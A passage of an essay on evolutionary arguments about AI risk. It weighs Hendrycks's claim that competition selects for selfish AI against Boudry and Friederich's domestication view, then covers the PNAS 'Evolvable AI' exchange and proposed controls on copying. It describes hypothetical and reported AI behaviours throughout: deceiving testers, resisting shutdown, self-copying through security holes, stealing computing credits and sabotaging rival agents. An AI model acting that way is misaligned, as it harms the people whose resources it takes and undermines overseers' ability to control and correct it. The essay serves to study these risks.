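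The figure for dogs is awkward for Boudry and Friederich, because dogs are their main example and control of reproduction is their test. They could fairly reply that spaniels and other pedigree breeds are enough for their argument. Free-living dogs seem to be an intermediate case. People don't choose these dogs' mates, but they do kill dogs that bite, so there is still some selection for getting on with humans. Unauthorised copies of an AI system might be in a similar position if people deleted the ones that caused trouble. That would favour copies that were harmless or that nobody noticed, and neither kind would have to be useful.

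Lord and colleagues would drop control from the definition. They call a population domestic if it can't sustain itself outside an environment that humans have created. Brookshire (2025) reports that this definition includes dogs and bedbugs but excludes horses and pigs. Bedbugs depend on people completely but do nothing for them, so AI systems' dependence on people for computers and electricity doesn't have to make those systems useful.

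### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

Even careful breeders may lower their standards when they compete with each other. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies towards deceptive and power-seeking AI systems. To test this, Boudry and Friederich look at two other dangerous technologies that developed under competition.

The first is aviation, where airlines compete for passengers and flying has become much safer. Boudry and Friederich attribute this partly to passengers, who want above all to arrive alive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the costly legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy.

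The second is nuclear power, which now causes very few deaths per unit of energy compared with other sources, even counting accidents and waste. Measures such as the estimated frequency of reactor core damage have also improved over the decades. Some early critics had instead predicted that companies would compete to build cheap reactors quickly and that safety standards would suffer.

These cases show that competition doesn't always make a technology more dangerous, but they can't show that competition made it safer. Boudry and Friederich themselves attribute safer flying partly to physics, engineering and regulation. Boudry thinks nuclear power became so safe mainly because the public feared radiation, and that the resulting rules are now excessive.

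Two successes are also a small sample, and air travel is a favourable case because passengers have their own lives at stake. The victims of a scam agent are not its customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Boudry notes that tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible, as an example of harm that comes from human intentions without any blind selection. The example also shows that customers don't always protect themselves, since a product can sell well while harming the people who buy it.

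Boudry and Friederich concede that AI differs from these older technologies in two ways. One is its range of uses. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on a limited number of well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, and work out what might cause them. A general-purpose AI system could help somebody make a biological weapon, help a small group concentrate power, or take over computers itself, and there are probably risks that nobody has thought of. Boudry and Friederich accept that this makes regulation harder, but they don't see why it would favour selfishness, because people who want different things from a system with many uses will test it in many ways.

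The other difference is that engineers understand why an aircraft flies but often can't explain why a language model gives a particular answer. Boudry and Friederich reply that for most of history, breeders knew nothing about DNA and still produced the animals and crops they wanted. Even today, some plant breeders expose genes to radiation to cause random mutations.

The comparison with domesticated animals is a good reply to the claim that opacity makes selection blind, since a breeder can see that a dog is friendly without understanding its genes. It is less reassuring about safety, because breeding has sometimes made a crop poisonous by reactivating a dormant gene, which Boudry and Friederich say has often happened with potatoes. A grower can test a new potato for poison before selling it, but a developer may not know what to test a new model for, and a fault may appear only in circumstances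 that the tests didn't include.

### If humans stop choosing

Boudry and Friederich say explicitly that their argument holds only if AI systems don't go feral. If varied systems copy themselves without human supervision and compete for survival, resources and reproduction over many generations, we should expect systems with "animal-like agency". Such systems might seek dominance and resist being switched off. If they were also superintelligent, they could gravely endanger human societies.

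Domingos imagined a version of this called Robotic Park, in which an army tries to breed the ultimate soldier. Millions of robots live in ten thousand square miles of jungle and fight for control of a factory at its centre. The winners program the factory's 3D printers to make more robots like themselves, and the robots become smarter and deadlier over time. The army built the park on purpose but doesn't choose which robots reproduce, so the selection inside it is blind.

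Boudry and Friederich can't rule out that a rogue actor will build something similar, or that somebody will release self-copying systems by mistake. Boudry wrote in 2026 that such a release seems bound to happen eventually, though he doesn't expect it to end the world. According to Boudry, Friederich was at first much more worried than he was about AI in general. By the end, Friederich had become less worried about evolution in particular, and Boudry had become more worried about it.

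Boudry and Friederich say that AI systems stay domesticated only if humans always control their reproduction and decisions to copy or discard them follow some overall plan. It isn't clear how much supervision this requires. The shop with the monthly script seems to qualify, because its owner chose the rule. It is less clear whether it would still qualify if the owner hadn't looked at the results for three years. The test also doesn't apply to a system that makes no copies. A forgotten trading agent on a prepaid server is neither domesticated nor feral, because there is no reproduction to control, but it may still be running for nobody's benefit.

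Even if humans lost control, Boudry and Friederich don't think blind evolution would necessarily follow. A capable AI system that understood its own situation might plan its successors, deciding which features to keep and which to remove. They see no reason to think its choices would be any blinder than a human breeder's, and they ask why a superintelligent system would leave its own development to a "bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution".

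Boudry and Friederich see this as continuing a long trend. By their figures, humans and their livestock already make up more than 96% of mammals by weight, and people increasingly decide which livestock breed. Laws and languages used to develop without much oversight, but people now revise them deliberately. Boudry and Friederich call these thoughts tentative and admit that nobody understands very well how an AI system would redesign itself.

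If they are right, there is less reason to expect selfishness, but also less reason to expect usefulness. Dogs suit people because people chose which ones to breed. An AI system that picked its own successors would choose by its own criteria, and the successors would be useful to an operator only if usefulness were one of those criteria.

Planning by each system also doesn't stop selection between systems. Suppose a hundred AI systems each design their successors carefully, and three of them design successors that copy themselves onto every computer they can reach. After a few rounds, most systems will descend from those three, even if the other ninety-seven planned just as well. The managers of Alchian's firms also made plans, but competition still determined which firms survived.

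## The case that competition selects for harmful traits

A kennel owner who wants gentle dogs can keep only gentle dogs without going out of business. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks companies and governments have much less freedom when they choose AI systems, because they have to keep up with their rivals. His argument has four steps:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.
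2. Competing firms and states will adopt whatever works best, and will supervise it less and less.
3. The systems that spread most will be the ones that take over human roles, deceive people, gain power and are hard to switch off.
4. Kindness to humans will not evolve to offset this, because the mechanisms that sustain altruism in nature would not extend to us.

Hendrycks accepts much of the economic case. In his account, operators adopt AI systems because the systems are useful to them, and operators who refuse fall behind. This does not reassure him, because a system can be useful to its operator and still have all the traits in step 3.

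Hendrycks states the conclusion more cautiously in his 2023 paper, where he says evolutionary forces "could" make the most influential AI agents selfish, than in his lecture slides on the same argument, where he says advanced AI systems "will" be selfish.

### A race to delegate

In his TIME essay *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, Hendrycks imagines a chief executive with a new AI assistant. At first it drafts emails and suggests purchases. After some months without errors, it controls the whole inbox, and later it can use the company's bank accounts. The chief executive sees more cautious companies falling behind, so they give the assistant broader tasks, such as designing the next product, and supervise it less. Eventually the chief executive is in charge only in name.

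A simple example shows what this requires. Suppose two delivery companies share a market worth $20 million a year. Each has an AI agent that sets prices and assigns drivers, and each spends $1 million a year on staff who check the agent's decisions. A company that stops checking can respond faster. If only one company stops, it takes 70% of the market, but uncaught mistakes cost it $3 million a year. If both stop, they split the market equally and both pay for mistakes. The table shows one company's yearly profit.

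| | Rival keeps checking | Rival stops checking |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps checking | $9 million | $5 million |
| Company stops checking | $11 million | $7 million |

Whatever the rival does, a company earns $2 million more if it stops checking. So both companies stop, and each earns $7 million instead of $9 million. They also have less control over their businesses. After a few years the staff who did the checking will have left, and neither company could easily resume it.

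The result depends on what mistakes cost the company that makes them. If they cost more than $5 million a year, both companies would keep checking. If they cost less than $1 million, both companies would gain from stopping, and the race would do them no harm. Mistakes are expensive for airlines, Boudry and Friederich's example, because passengers care so much about safety. But harm to other people doesn't affect the companies' choice unless they have to pay for it, so if the agent's mistakes mostly hurt pedestrians who never sue, the companies will stop checking however many are hurt.

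A government could also change the result by fining companies for using unchecked agents. Any fine above $2 million a year would be enough here. Hendrycks supports regulation and, like Boudry and Friederich, takes aviation as a model. He cites a 95% fall in American commercial aviation deaths over twenty years. But a fine only helps if it applies to both companies, and a government can't fine a rival state's army.

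Hendrycks gives a numerical example of a war in which commanders estimate a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they give them more autonomy. If they don't and the enemy does, they are certain to lose the war. If the autonomous weapons would otherwise win, taking the risk makes sense unless losing control would be more than ten times as bad as defeat. It might well be, since it could kill everyone, including people in countries that took no part in the war. But Hendrycks points out that people at war often see defeat as the end of everything too.

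### What counts as selfish

If supervision gets weaker, the systems that spread may be those that are hard to remove, powerful, or deceptive. Hendrycks argues that a company is much more likely to get rid of an AI system that is simple to deactivate than one it has built into its daily operations. Power helps an agent spread because an agent with more money and influence can do more for its operator. Deception can help too, because an operator who sees only results will order more copies of the agent with the best results, even if it got them by misleading a regulator.

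Hendrycks sums up these traits as selfishness, in the biologist's sense of the word. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mother can then mate again sooner. A male that cared for all cubs equally would have fewer of his own. The lions don't intend to spread their genes, but they behave as if they did. An AI system is selfish in this sense if its behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whatever it wants, if anything. Hendrycks says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly.

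By Hendrycks's definition, the spreadsheet programs that replaced bookkeepers were selfish. Boudry and Friederich use the word much more narrowly, for a system that has its own continued existence as a goal, so part of their disagreement with Hendrycks is about what the word means. Companies often buy software to save on wages, so competition plausibly favours AI systems that are selfish in Hendrycks's sense, but it is much harder to show that it favours systems that would resist being switched off.

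Hendrycks's evidence mostly supports the weaker claim. His TIME essay describes how social media platforms keep and refine the recommendation algorithms that hold users' attention and drop the others. Platforms that refuse to use addictive methods lose out. The operators are selecting software that is good for them and, in his view, very bad for society. But the algorithms do nothing to protect themselves, and the platforms' engineers can replace them at any time.

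Hendrycks also argues that competition has eroded safety throughout the history of AI, with developers at each stage giving up some understanding of their systems in return for better performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Twenty years later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing millions of games against itself, and its decisions are much harder to explain. Large language models then gained abilities that their developers had neither planned nor wanted, such as explaining how to build a bomb.

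This is good evidence that developers will choose performance over transparency, but weaker evidence about control because, as Boudry noted, stronger chess programs have not been harder to control.

### Why altruism might not extend to humans

Hendrycks goes through the mechanisms that produce altruism in nature and argues that they would not make AI systems altruistic toward humans. This answers the hope an optimist could have that AI systems will evolve to be kind, as some animals have. Vampire bats, for example, share blood with hungry members of their group, and worker ants spend their lives raising the queen's young.

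The best-known explanation of how evolution produces altruism is kinship. By the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping a relative spreads if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, is greater than the loss to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the gene spreads if an animal gives up one offspring so that its sibling can raise three more, because half of three is more than one. The relatedness between humans and AI systems is about zero, so no benefit to us would be large enough. Between two exact copies of an AI system it would be one, and any benefit larger than the loss would be enough. Kin selection would therefore make AI systems help each other. Hendrycks remarks that we are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we wouldn't want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows.

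Reciprocity works between unrelated individuals as long as each has something to offer. People now have plenty to offer AI systems, including electricity and money. Hendrycks expects this to change once AI systems are far more capable than we are, just as people rarely bother to cooperate with ravens. He makes a similar argument about competition between groups, where a group of AI systems would benefit from including humans only while the humans contributed something. Animals that are kind within their own group, such as chimpanzees, can be vicious to outsiders.

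Hendrycks doubts that we can rely on very intelligent systems to work out for themselves that harming people is wrong. He argues that this would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the systems act on them. Even if each condition had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true would be only about 51%.

These are decent reasons not to expect kindness from AI systems that evolve on their own. But dogs are not our kin either, and breeders made most of them gentle by choosing which ones to keep. So the fourth step of the argument holds only if people have stopped making such choices about AI systems, or would now lose too much by making them.

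### The charge of shifting definitions

Boudry and Friederich's main criticism is that Hendrycks proves natural selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, which includes breeding, but then predicts selfishness, which they say we should expect only from blind selection.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites in support of his argument, makes the gap easier to see. If offspring inherit a trait exactly, the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next is

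change in average = covariance of trait and fitness ÷ average fitness

The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer.

Suppose half the AI agents in a population are deceptive. If deceptive agents leave three copies each and honest ones leave two, the share of deceptive agents rises from 50% to 60% in one round. If operators catch half of the deceptive agents and delete them before they can be copied, deceptive agents leave 1.5 copies each on average, and their share falls to about 43%. Both cases are natural selection by Lewontin's standard. We can use the equation to calculate how quickly deception spreads or declines once we know how many copies each kind of agent leaves, but not to determine which kind leaves more.

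In an appendix, Hendrycks gives two reasons for ignoring the difference between natural and artificial selection. One is Godfrey-Smith's point that the difference doesn't matter to biological theory, but that point doesn't help predict traits.

Hendrycks's other, better reason is that people who select AI systems under competition often have to choose the ones that keep them in business over the ones they would like. He thinks we can call it natural selection when someone selects an AI system to make it more competitive, and on that view nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. He adds that a developer who rejects selfish systems can't stop others from building them, and that people may discover a bad trait only after they depend on the system.

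Boudry and Friederich answer that the traits competition rewards depend on customers, regulators and courts. Selfish systems have no obvious advantage when the criteria are things like consumer satisfaction and compliance with safety rules. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that some AI systems already show signs of deceptive behaviour that their programmers didn't intend, but they know of no compelling reason to expect selection to build up hidden selfishness. That would require each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever responding effectively.

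The charge is correct that selfishness does not follow directly from Lewontin's conditions. It also weakens the claim in Hendrycks's slides that the danger from selection is only a question of degree. If selection can favour either obedience or selfishness, stronger selection could just as well make AI systems obedient faster.

A narrower claim about competition still holds. If a trait raises an operator's profit and the harm falls on other people, competing operators will select for it, even if they all wish they didn't have to. The same is true of harmful traits that operators can't detect. This is enough to explain the addictive algorithms and the unchecked delivery agents. It would explain AI systems that resist being switched off only if resisting were profitable or went unnoticed.

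Some later versions of the argument don't address this problem. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, moves from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness in much the same way. It also counts an AI system as selfish if the system helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand.

The version in the TIME essay is stronger because it specifies who does the selecting and why. Hendrycks predicts that people themselves will select against AI systems that are easy to turn off, because they will come to depend on systems that are harder to turn off. So far, though, the large developers have kept retiring models within a few years of release, including models that many customers relied on.

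### Selection among interacting agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, takes up part of Hendrycks's argument more cautiously. It distinguishes selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist even when nothing adapts. The delivery companies are an example of competition without selection, since each makes a single decision and no agent is copied. A race to delegate therefore doesn't require selection. Selection would add to the danger if the companies went on to copy and modify the agents that earned the most, because harmful traits that nobody had chosen could then build up.

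Hammond and colleagues consider training the most important selection pressure on today's leading systems. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve its score. They compare this to the development of a single organism, and compare the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. They expect that replacing agents based on how they perform after release could become more important.

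They think it plausible that competition would favour traits such as aggression, dishonesty and spite, especially if operators judge agents by how well they do relative to others. Suppose two trading agents could each earn $10, but one sabotages the other and then earns $8 while its rival earns $3. An operator who keeps whichever agent earns more than its rival will keep the saboteur, so selection favours a trait that leaves the operator with an agent earning $8 instead of $10.

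Hammond and colleagues also describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which language models played a game where each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. Later generations of agents could inherit successful strategies from earlier ones. Agents based on Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time across the generations. Those based on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those based on Gemini were often below 60%.

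The same game and the same kind of inheritance led to different results depending on which model the agents started from. This is evidence against the idea that selection pushes all AI systems towards selfishness. But the models are now old, and the agents were cooperating with each other, which Hendrycks expects AI systems to do anyway. We can learn little from the experiment about how such agents would treat people.

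### The dispute over indifferent AI systems

Philosophers have also argued about whether selection would favour AI systems that care about humans. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper discusses four ways humanity might survive. Technical barriers could stop progress, people could ban the research, the systems could have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

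Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that there will be strong selection pressure to design AI systems that are not indifferent to people. They expect developers to build AI workers that promote some people's welfare over other people's, and they expect this to lead to significant conflict with humans. They are replying to the suggestion that an indifferent system might have no reason to harm people.

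In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc grants that developers will want systems that care about human affairs, but denies that such systems would therefore destroy humanity. He points out that nation-states also favour some people over others and come into conflict, and that this alone doesn't show they will wipe everyone out. He adds that if incentives favour systems that care about human affairs, they should even more strongly favour systems that don't want to destroy humanity.

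In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. They add that they are considering thousands of years, over which nation-states do pose serious risks of extinction-level catastrophes.

Svarc seems right that it takes a separate argument to show that AI systems that care about human affairs would destroy humanity. His point about incentives is also strong where developers can tell what kind of system they are getting, since hardly any customer would pay for one that wanted to kill everyone. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne define the destruction of humanity broadly enough to include people losing the ability to make meaningful choices and control their own future. A race to delegate decisions to AI systems could cause that loss even if no system wished anyone harm, and customers would pay for the delegation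 at every stage.

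## The case that control of copying is what matters

Hendrycks thinks competition can make AI systems dangerous even while people are choosing them. In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels worry more about what happens once people no longer control which systems get copied. They define evolvable AI as systems whose parts, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. If they are right, we can expect the surviving systems to be useful only as long as somebody controls the copying.

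### Breeders and ecosystems

In the breeder scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction. Programmers have bred software this way since the 1960s. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several newer cases from the paper. For example, Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve a language model's instructions by varying them and keeping the versions that work best. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning.

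In the ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the criteria for which variants get copied. The variants that leave the most copies are those that happen to be good at spreading, lasting, taking resources or getting around restrictions.

Suppose two AI agents do odd jobs online, and each earns $120 a month. One pays $100 a month for its server. The other steals computing credits from a stranger, so it spends only $20. Each agent starts a copy of itself whenever it has saved $100, and the copies do the same. If there is enough work for all of them, after ten months there will be 4 of the honest agent and 1,024 of the thief, counting the originals. Theft spreads without anyone selecting for it, because it leaves an agent more money to spend on copies.

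Müller and colleagues expect such results in general. They write in their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, that selfish replication in open environments "reliably" leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Part of their evidence is Tierra, a closed digital world from more than thirty years ago in which parasites evolved among self-copying programs.

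The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, calls the paper's biological analysis sound and comprehensive. He says that domesticated AI systems would serve humanity "or, at least, whoever owns the machine".

### Developments that could narrow the gap

Müller and colleagues think current research is bringing AI closer to the ecosystem scenario, although most of it is still done in closed test environments under human supervision. Developers already automate the search for better prompts and models, and some agents improve their own code. Researchers can use the RepliBench tests to study whether an AI system can deploy itself, acquire resources and write code that spreads.

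Rana and Singh (2026), commenting on the paper in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, describe a more recent example called Continual Harness. In it, an agent revises its prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one long run, without anybody resetting its environment.

AI systems could also evolve faster than animals. A copied agent can start with everything its parent wrote down, whereas a puppy doesn't inherit the tricks its mother learned. If an agent that books train tickets records that a railway's website rejects foreign cards, every later copy of its memory file will contain that fact. Agents can also borrow code from unrelated software, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other bacteria. And a language model can propose changes based on some evidence that they will work, whereas mutations are random.

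Bigger improvements also spread much faster. If the more useful system in the domestication example had a 50% advantage instead of 5%, it would make up half the population after about 17 rounds instead of 142.

Faster variation doesn't in itself move AI out of the breeder scenario, because a breeder with better variants to choose from still decides which ones to copy. But if people lost control of copying, faster variation would leave them less time to regain it.

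### Danger before human-level intelligence

Many discussions of AI risk focus on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, the point at which AI would match humans at all mental tasks. Müller and colleagues consider this threshold arbitrary. In a passage Boudry quotes, they suggest that a more critical milestone may be when AI systems become complex enough to evolve further complexity.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* uses rabies to explain why AI systems could become dangerous well before AGI. The virus has no intelligence, but it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. The announcement adds that AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would "sooner or later" divert resources that we need to survive. Harm on that scale wouldn't require hostility,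 since cyanobacteria made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier organisms just by producing oxygen.

These examples show that an organism can do great damage without being clever, but they are weaker evidence that AI systems will do so soon. The rabies virus descends from a long line of viruses that had already evolved to infect animals, while an AI system that escaped tomorrow would have no such ancestors. The argument about resources also depends on people letting the copies multiply until the shortage became serious, but they might well start unplugging machines much earlier.

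Müller and colleagues acknowledge that AI doesn't yet meet the conditions of self-maintenance and open-ended evolution. People still maintain AI systems, and developers' deployment rules still limit how they can evolve.

### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry criticised the paper in an essay and then in a shorter letter to PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered him on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*, and he responded in *What Does AI Want?*

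Both sides think that if AI systems reproduced without human supervision and passed on their traits, selection could make them selfish and dangerous. Both want to prevent this, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. So neither side counts on AI systems staying useful to their operators once people lose control of copying. They disagree about how close that loss of control is and how bad it would be.

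### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and pass it on. Müller and colleagues think so many people now copy and select such models that the result looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". They also point out that selection continues after release. A company may select for docility, but platforms may then favour versions that hold people's attention or get past filters, and criminals may favour versions that are good at attacking computers. Later selection could therefore restore traits that the company had removed.

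Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, as it was with medieval crops, and that a criminal who selects a model because it is good at hacking is also a breeder.

Boudry seems to classify these cases correctly. A hobbyist chooses to fine-tune a model and upload it, and other people choose to download it. The systems that spread are useful to somebody, even if that person is a criminal.

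But having many breeders makes it more likely that one will lose control. Suppose 10,000 people experiment with self-copying agents, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of releasing one by accident. The chance of at least one release within a year is about 63%, and the other people can't undo it by being careful. Open weights are therefore weak evidence that the ecosystem scenario has already begun, but they are a good reason to think it could begin without any company or government deciding to start it.

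### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues have another objection to the comparison with domesticated animals. Farmers have selected for traits like milk yield and large ears of maize, which don't help a cow or a maize plant escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people have so far kept control of other species partly by being cleverer than them. On this view, each time developers succeed in selecting for more capable AI, they narrow the gap in ability that their control depends on.

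Boudry replies that greater ability doesn't bring a desire to escape, and gives his usual example of chess programs. In *What Does AI Want?* he distinguishes two meanings of "goal": an animal's goals are lasting drives tied to a sense of self and an impulse to stay alive, while a program's are narrow targets that depend on the context. A language model that nobody is using, he writes, will "just sit there". He also cites the researcher Eric Drexler, who observes that AI products increasingly consist of many specialised models, which the software starts as needed for short tasks. Such a product has no single, lasting agent that could want to survive.

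The two sides are partly talking about different things. Müller and colleagues are right that abilities such as programming and finding security holes weaken containment, and Boudry is right that having these abilities doesn't give a system a reason to use them. A farmer who bred cows for skill at opening gates would need better gates even if the cows had no wish to leave. But in the ecosystem scenario, copying can spread even if most systems have no motive to copy themselves. If one in a thousand copies itself for any reason, perhaps because a user told it to, its descendants are the ones that will multiply.

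Developers select AI systems for obedience as well as ability. The HUN-REN announcement acknowledges that domestication made animals easier to control. Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has led companies to build better tools for alignment (making systems do what people intend) and that newer models do better on alignment tests. The outcome depends on whether obedience keeps pace with ability, and neither side offers a way to measure that.

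### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The parties also disagree about a particular research system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues regard as one of the clearest signs that AI is moving towards open-ended evolution. The journalist Matthew Hutson, whom Slashdot's *AI Improves At Improving Itself Using an Evolutionary Trick* quotes, explains how it works. It starts with one agent that can read, write and run code with the help of a language model. It then repeats three steps:

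1. It picks an agent from its archive.
2. It tells the language model to make one change that might improve the agent's coding.
3. It tests the new agent, and can later use it as a parent if it works well enough or does something interestingly new.

The agents are made of code, so one that gets better at coding may also get better at improving agents. Müller and colleagues consider this feedback loop very important.

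Boudry points out that humans chose both tests. SWE-bench consists of bugs to fix, and Polyglot is a collection of programming exercises. An agent's chances of having offspring depend mostly on its scores, so he compares the system to a plant breeder with unusually good equipment.

Boudry has the better argument by the definitions of the two scenarios, because the machine automates variation while people still set the criterion and can stop the program. It works like the shop's monthly script, except that a language model writes the edits. As in the shop, though, nobody looks at each new agent before it becomes a parent, so the copying is already unattended. The machine would move towards the ecosystem scenario if its agents could change how it scores them or get themselves copied regardless of their scores.

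### Whether tests can catch rare failures

Müller and colleagues expect that as AI systems get more complex, people will judge them by their behaviour alone. They call this "phenotypic" evaluation, after the biological term for an organism's observable traits. They think it will miss rare but catastrophic failures, so even careful breeding could go wrong.

If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a catastrophic failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At ten million requests a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 failures a day. To rule out a rate of more than one failure a day, the developer would need about 30 million clean tests. This also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which they may not if the failure happens only on unusual requests.

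Boudry largely concedes the point, saying that selecting systems without understanding them is "not without risk". He again compares developers to dog breeders, but a dog that turns vicious can bite only the people near it, whereas a fault in a model is present in every copy, and the same input can trigger it in all of them on the same day. Müller and colleagues have the stronger case here, though it has little to do with evolution, since a model that nobody ever copied or modified could have such a fault too. The point matters for their wider argument mainly because one rare failure might be the release of a self-copying agent.

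They worry even more about models that mislead the people testing them. Boudry answers that real deception, in the biological sense, benefits the deceiver. A moth whose wings fool predators lives to have more offspring, but a released model's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone. That is probably true of most individual conversations, but it is less convincing about testing before release, because the results help determine which models the developer will copy. Boudry also replies that companies retrain a model when they find deceptive behaviour, which reduces the behaviour's chances of being copied, but this applies only to the deception they find.

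### How near the ecosystem scenario is

In their April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, whereas AI systems have always been domesticated. They replied that he had misunderstood. They meant that people knew before the pandemic how new diseases could jump from animals to humans, and that stricter regulation could have limited the danger. Boudry doubts this too, since many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. He thinks it will be just as hard to predict which feral AI systems might cause trouble.

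The July reply relies on two experiments for evidence that the danger is near. In one, AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so. In the other, language models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting security holes in the host computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities didn't come from evolution, but think the abilities make the transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

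Yet the April paper said that no known agent could fully self-replicate, according to The Brighter Side of News. Both statements can be true, because making a copy is only part of the task. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines autonomous replication as including earning money, acquiring computers, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting when something goes wrong. A system that can copy itself to another machine but can't keep the copy running will not produce a long line of copies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* judged in August 2025 that models had many of the necessary abilities and might acquire the rest within a few model generations.

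Nobody knows how much time is left, so the parties also argue about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further than the declaration and want policy to be based on the worst outcome that any expert opinion allows for, because that outcome includes the collapse of society. Boudry answers that precaution can also kill people. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of coal and other fossil fuels, and for the suspension of AstraZeneca's vaccine, though by his account the vaccine prevented more blood clots than it caused. But he allows that truly catastrophic risks may need a special rule.

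Cheap measures can be justified without a rule of always planning for the worst outcome, however unlikely, which would let the most pessimistic expert decide every policy. If a measure costs $10 million and prevents a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage, it is worth having even if the chance of the disaster without it is only one in 50,000. This may be why two sides that disagree so much about timing both support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Timing matters far more for expensive measures, such as restricting all open-weight models.

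Boudry also expects an escape to be less disastrous than Müller and colleagues do. He compares feral AI systems to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing a real catastrophe. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, though he admits that humans are an exception to the general pattern, because our ancestors drove several large animals to extinction. He also thinks obedient AI systems would help hunt down the feral ones. The record of computer viruses is somewhat reassuring, but people wrote those viruses, most of which couldn't learn from a failed attack.

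### Restricting copying, inheritance and selection

Interfering with any of Lewontin's three conditions should slow natural selection down. Müller and colleagues propose to do so in three ways.

Proponents want to restrict replication by requiring a person's approval before an agent deploys itself or sets up its own server. This would stop the odd-job agents from spending their savings on copies. Requiring approval for every copy would be impractical, though, because a cloud service that starts extra chatbots in busy periods can't wait for a person to approve each one. Regulators would probably have to let people approve a copying rule in advance, which would allow the shop's script.

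They also want to treat model variants as genetic material. Developers would record where each variant came from, and somebody would review adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a model) and merged models before use. Hugging Face already has partial records of this kind, which Laufer and colleagues used to trace its model families, but those records depend on what users choose to report.

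Their other proposal is to change which traits selection favors, especially through routine tests that penalize deception. Suppose, as before, that deceptive agents leave three copies each and honest agents leave two. To make deception rarer, tests would have to remove more than a third of the deceptive agents before they reproduced. Removing less than a third would only slow its spread.

The HUN-REN announcement goes further, saying that central human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be "absolute and complete" because partial control would favour systems that can escape it. Nobody has such control over models whose weights are already public. Partial controls could still make the first escape less likely, which both sides would count as a gain.

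Rana and Singh agree with the distinction between breeders and ecosystems, but think regulators can't enforce it without something to measure. They propose that regulators ask "Can this system become a lineage?" and look for five properties. The table applies these properties to the shop's email agents and to the forgotten trading agent on its prepaid server.

| Property | Email agents | Trading agent |
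|---|---|---|
| Creates new copies without a person | Yes, through the monthly script | No |
| Passes on changes to prompts, memory or code | Yes, in the instruction files | No, since it has no copies |
| Has a source of variation | Yes, random edits | Only if it rewrites its own notes |
| Faces selection pressure | Yes, customer ratings | Hardly any until the server contract ends |
| Can act on the outside world | Yes, by email | Yes, through a trading account |

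The email agents have all five properties, although they are useful and their owner can stop them at any time. The trading agent has few of these properties and benefits nobody. A regulator can use this kind of assessment for its intended purpose, identifying systems that might evolve, but not to determine whether a running system still benefits anyone.

Rana and Singh would therefore add conditions for release. A system couldn't acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. It would have to run in a restricted environment, with independent records of its riskier actions, and pass shutdown tests under conditions unlike its training. Developers would also have to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and merged models, and give each variant a digital signature that they could revoke. Rana and Singh call these conditions thresholds, but most are prohibitions or requirements,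 with no figure for how much copying or variation is too much.

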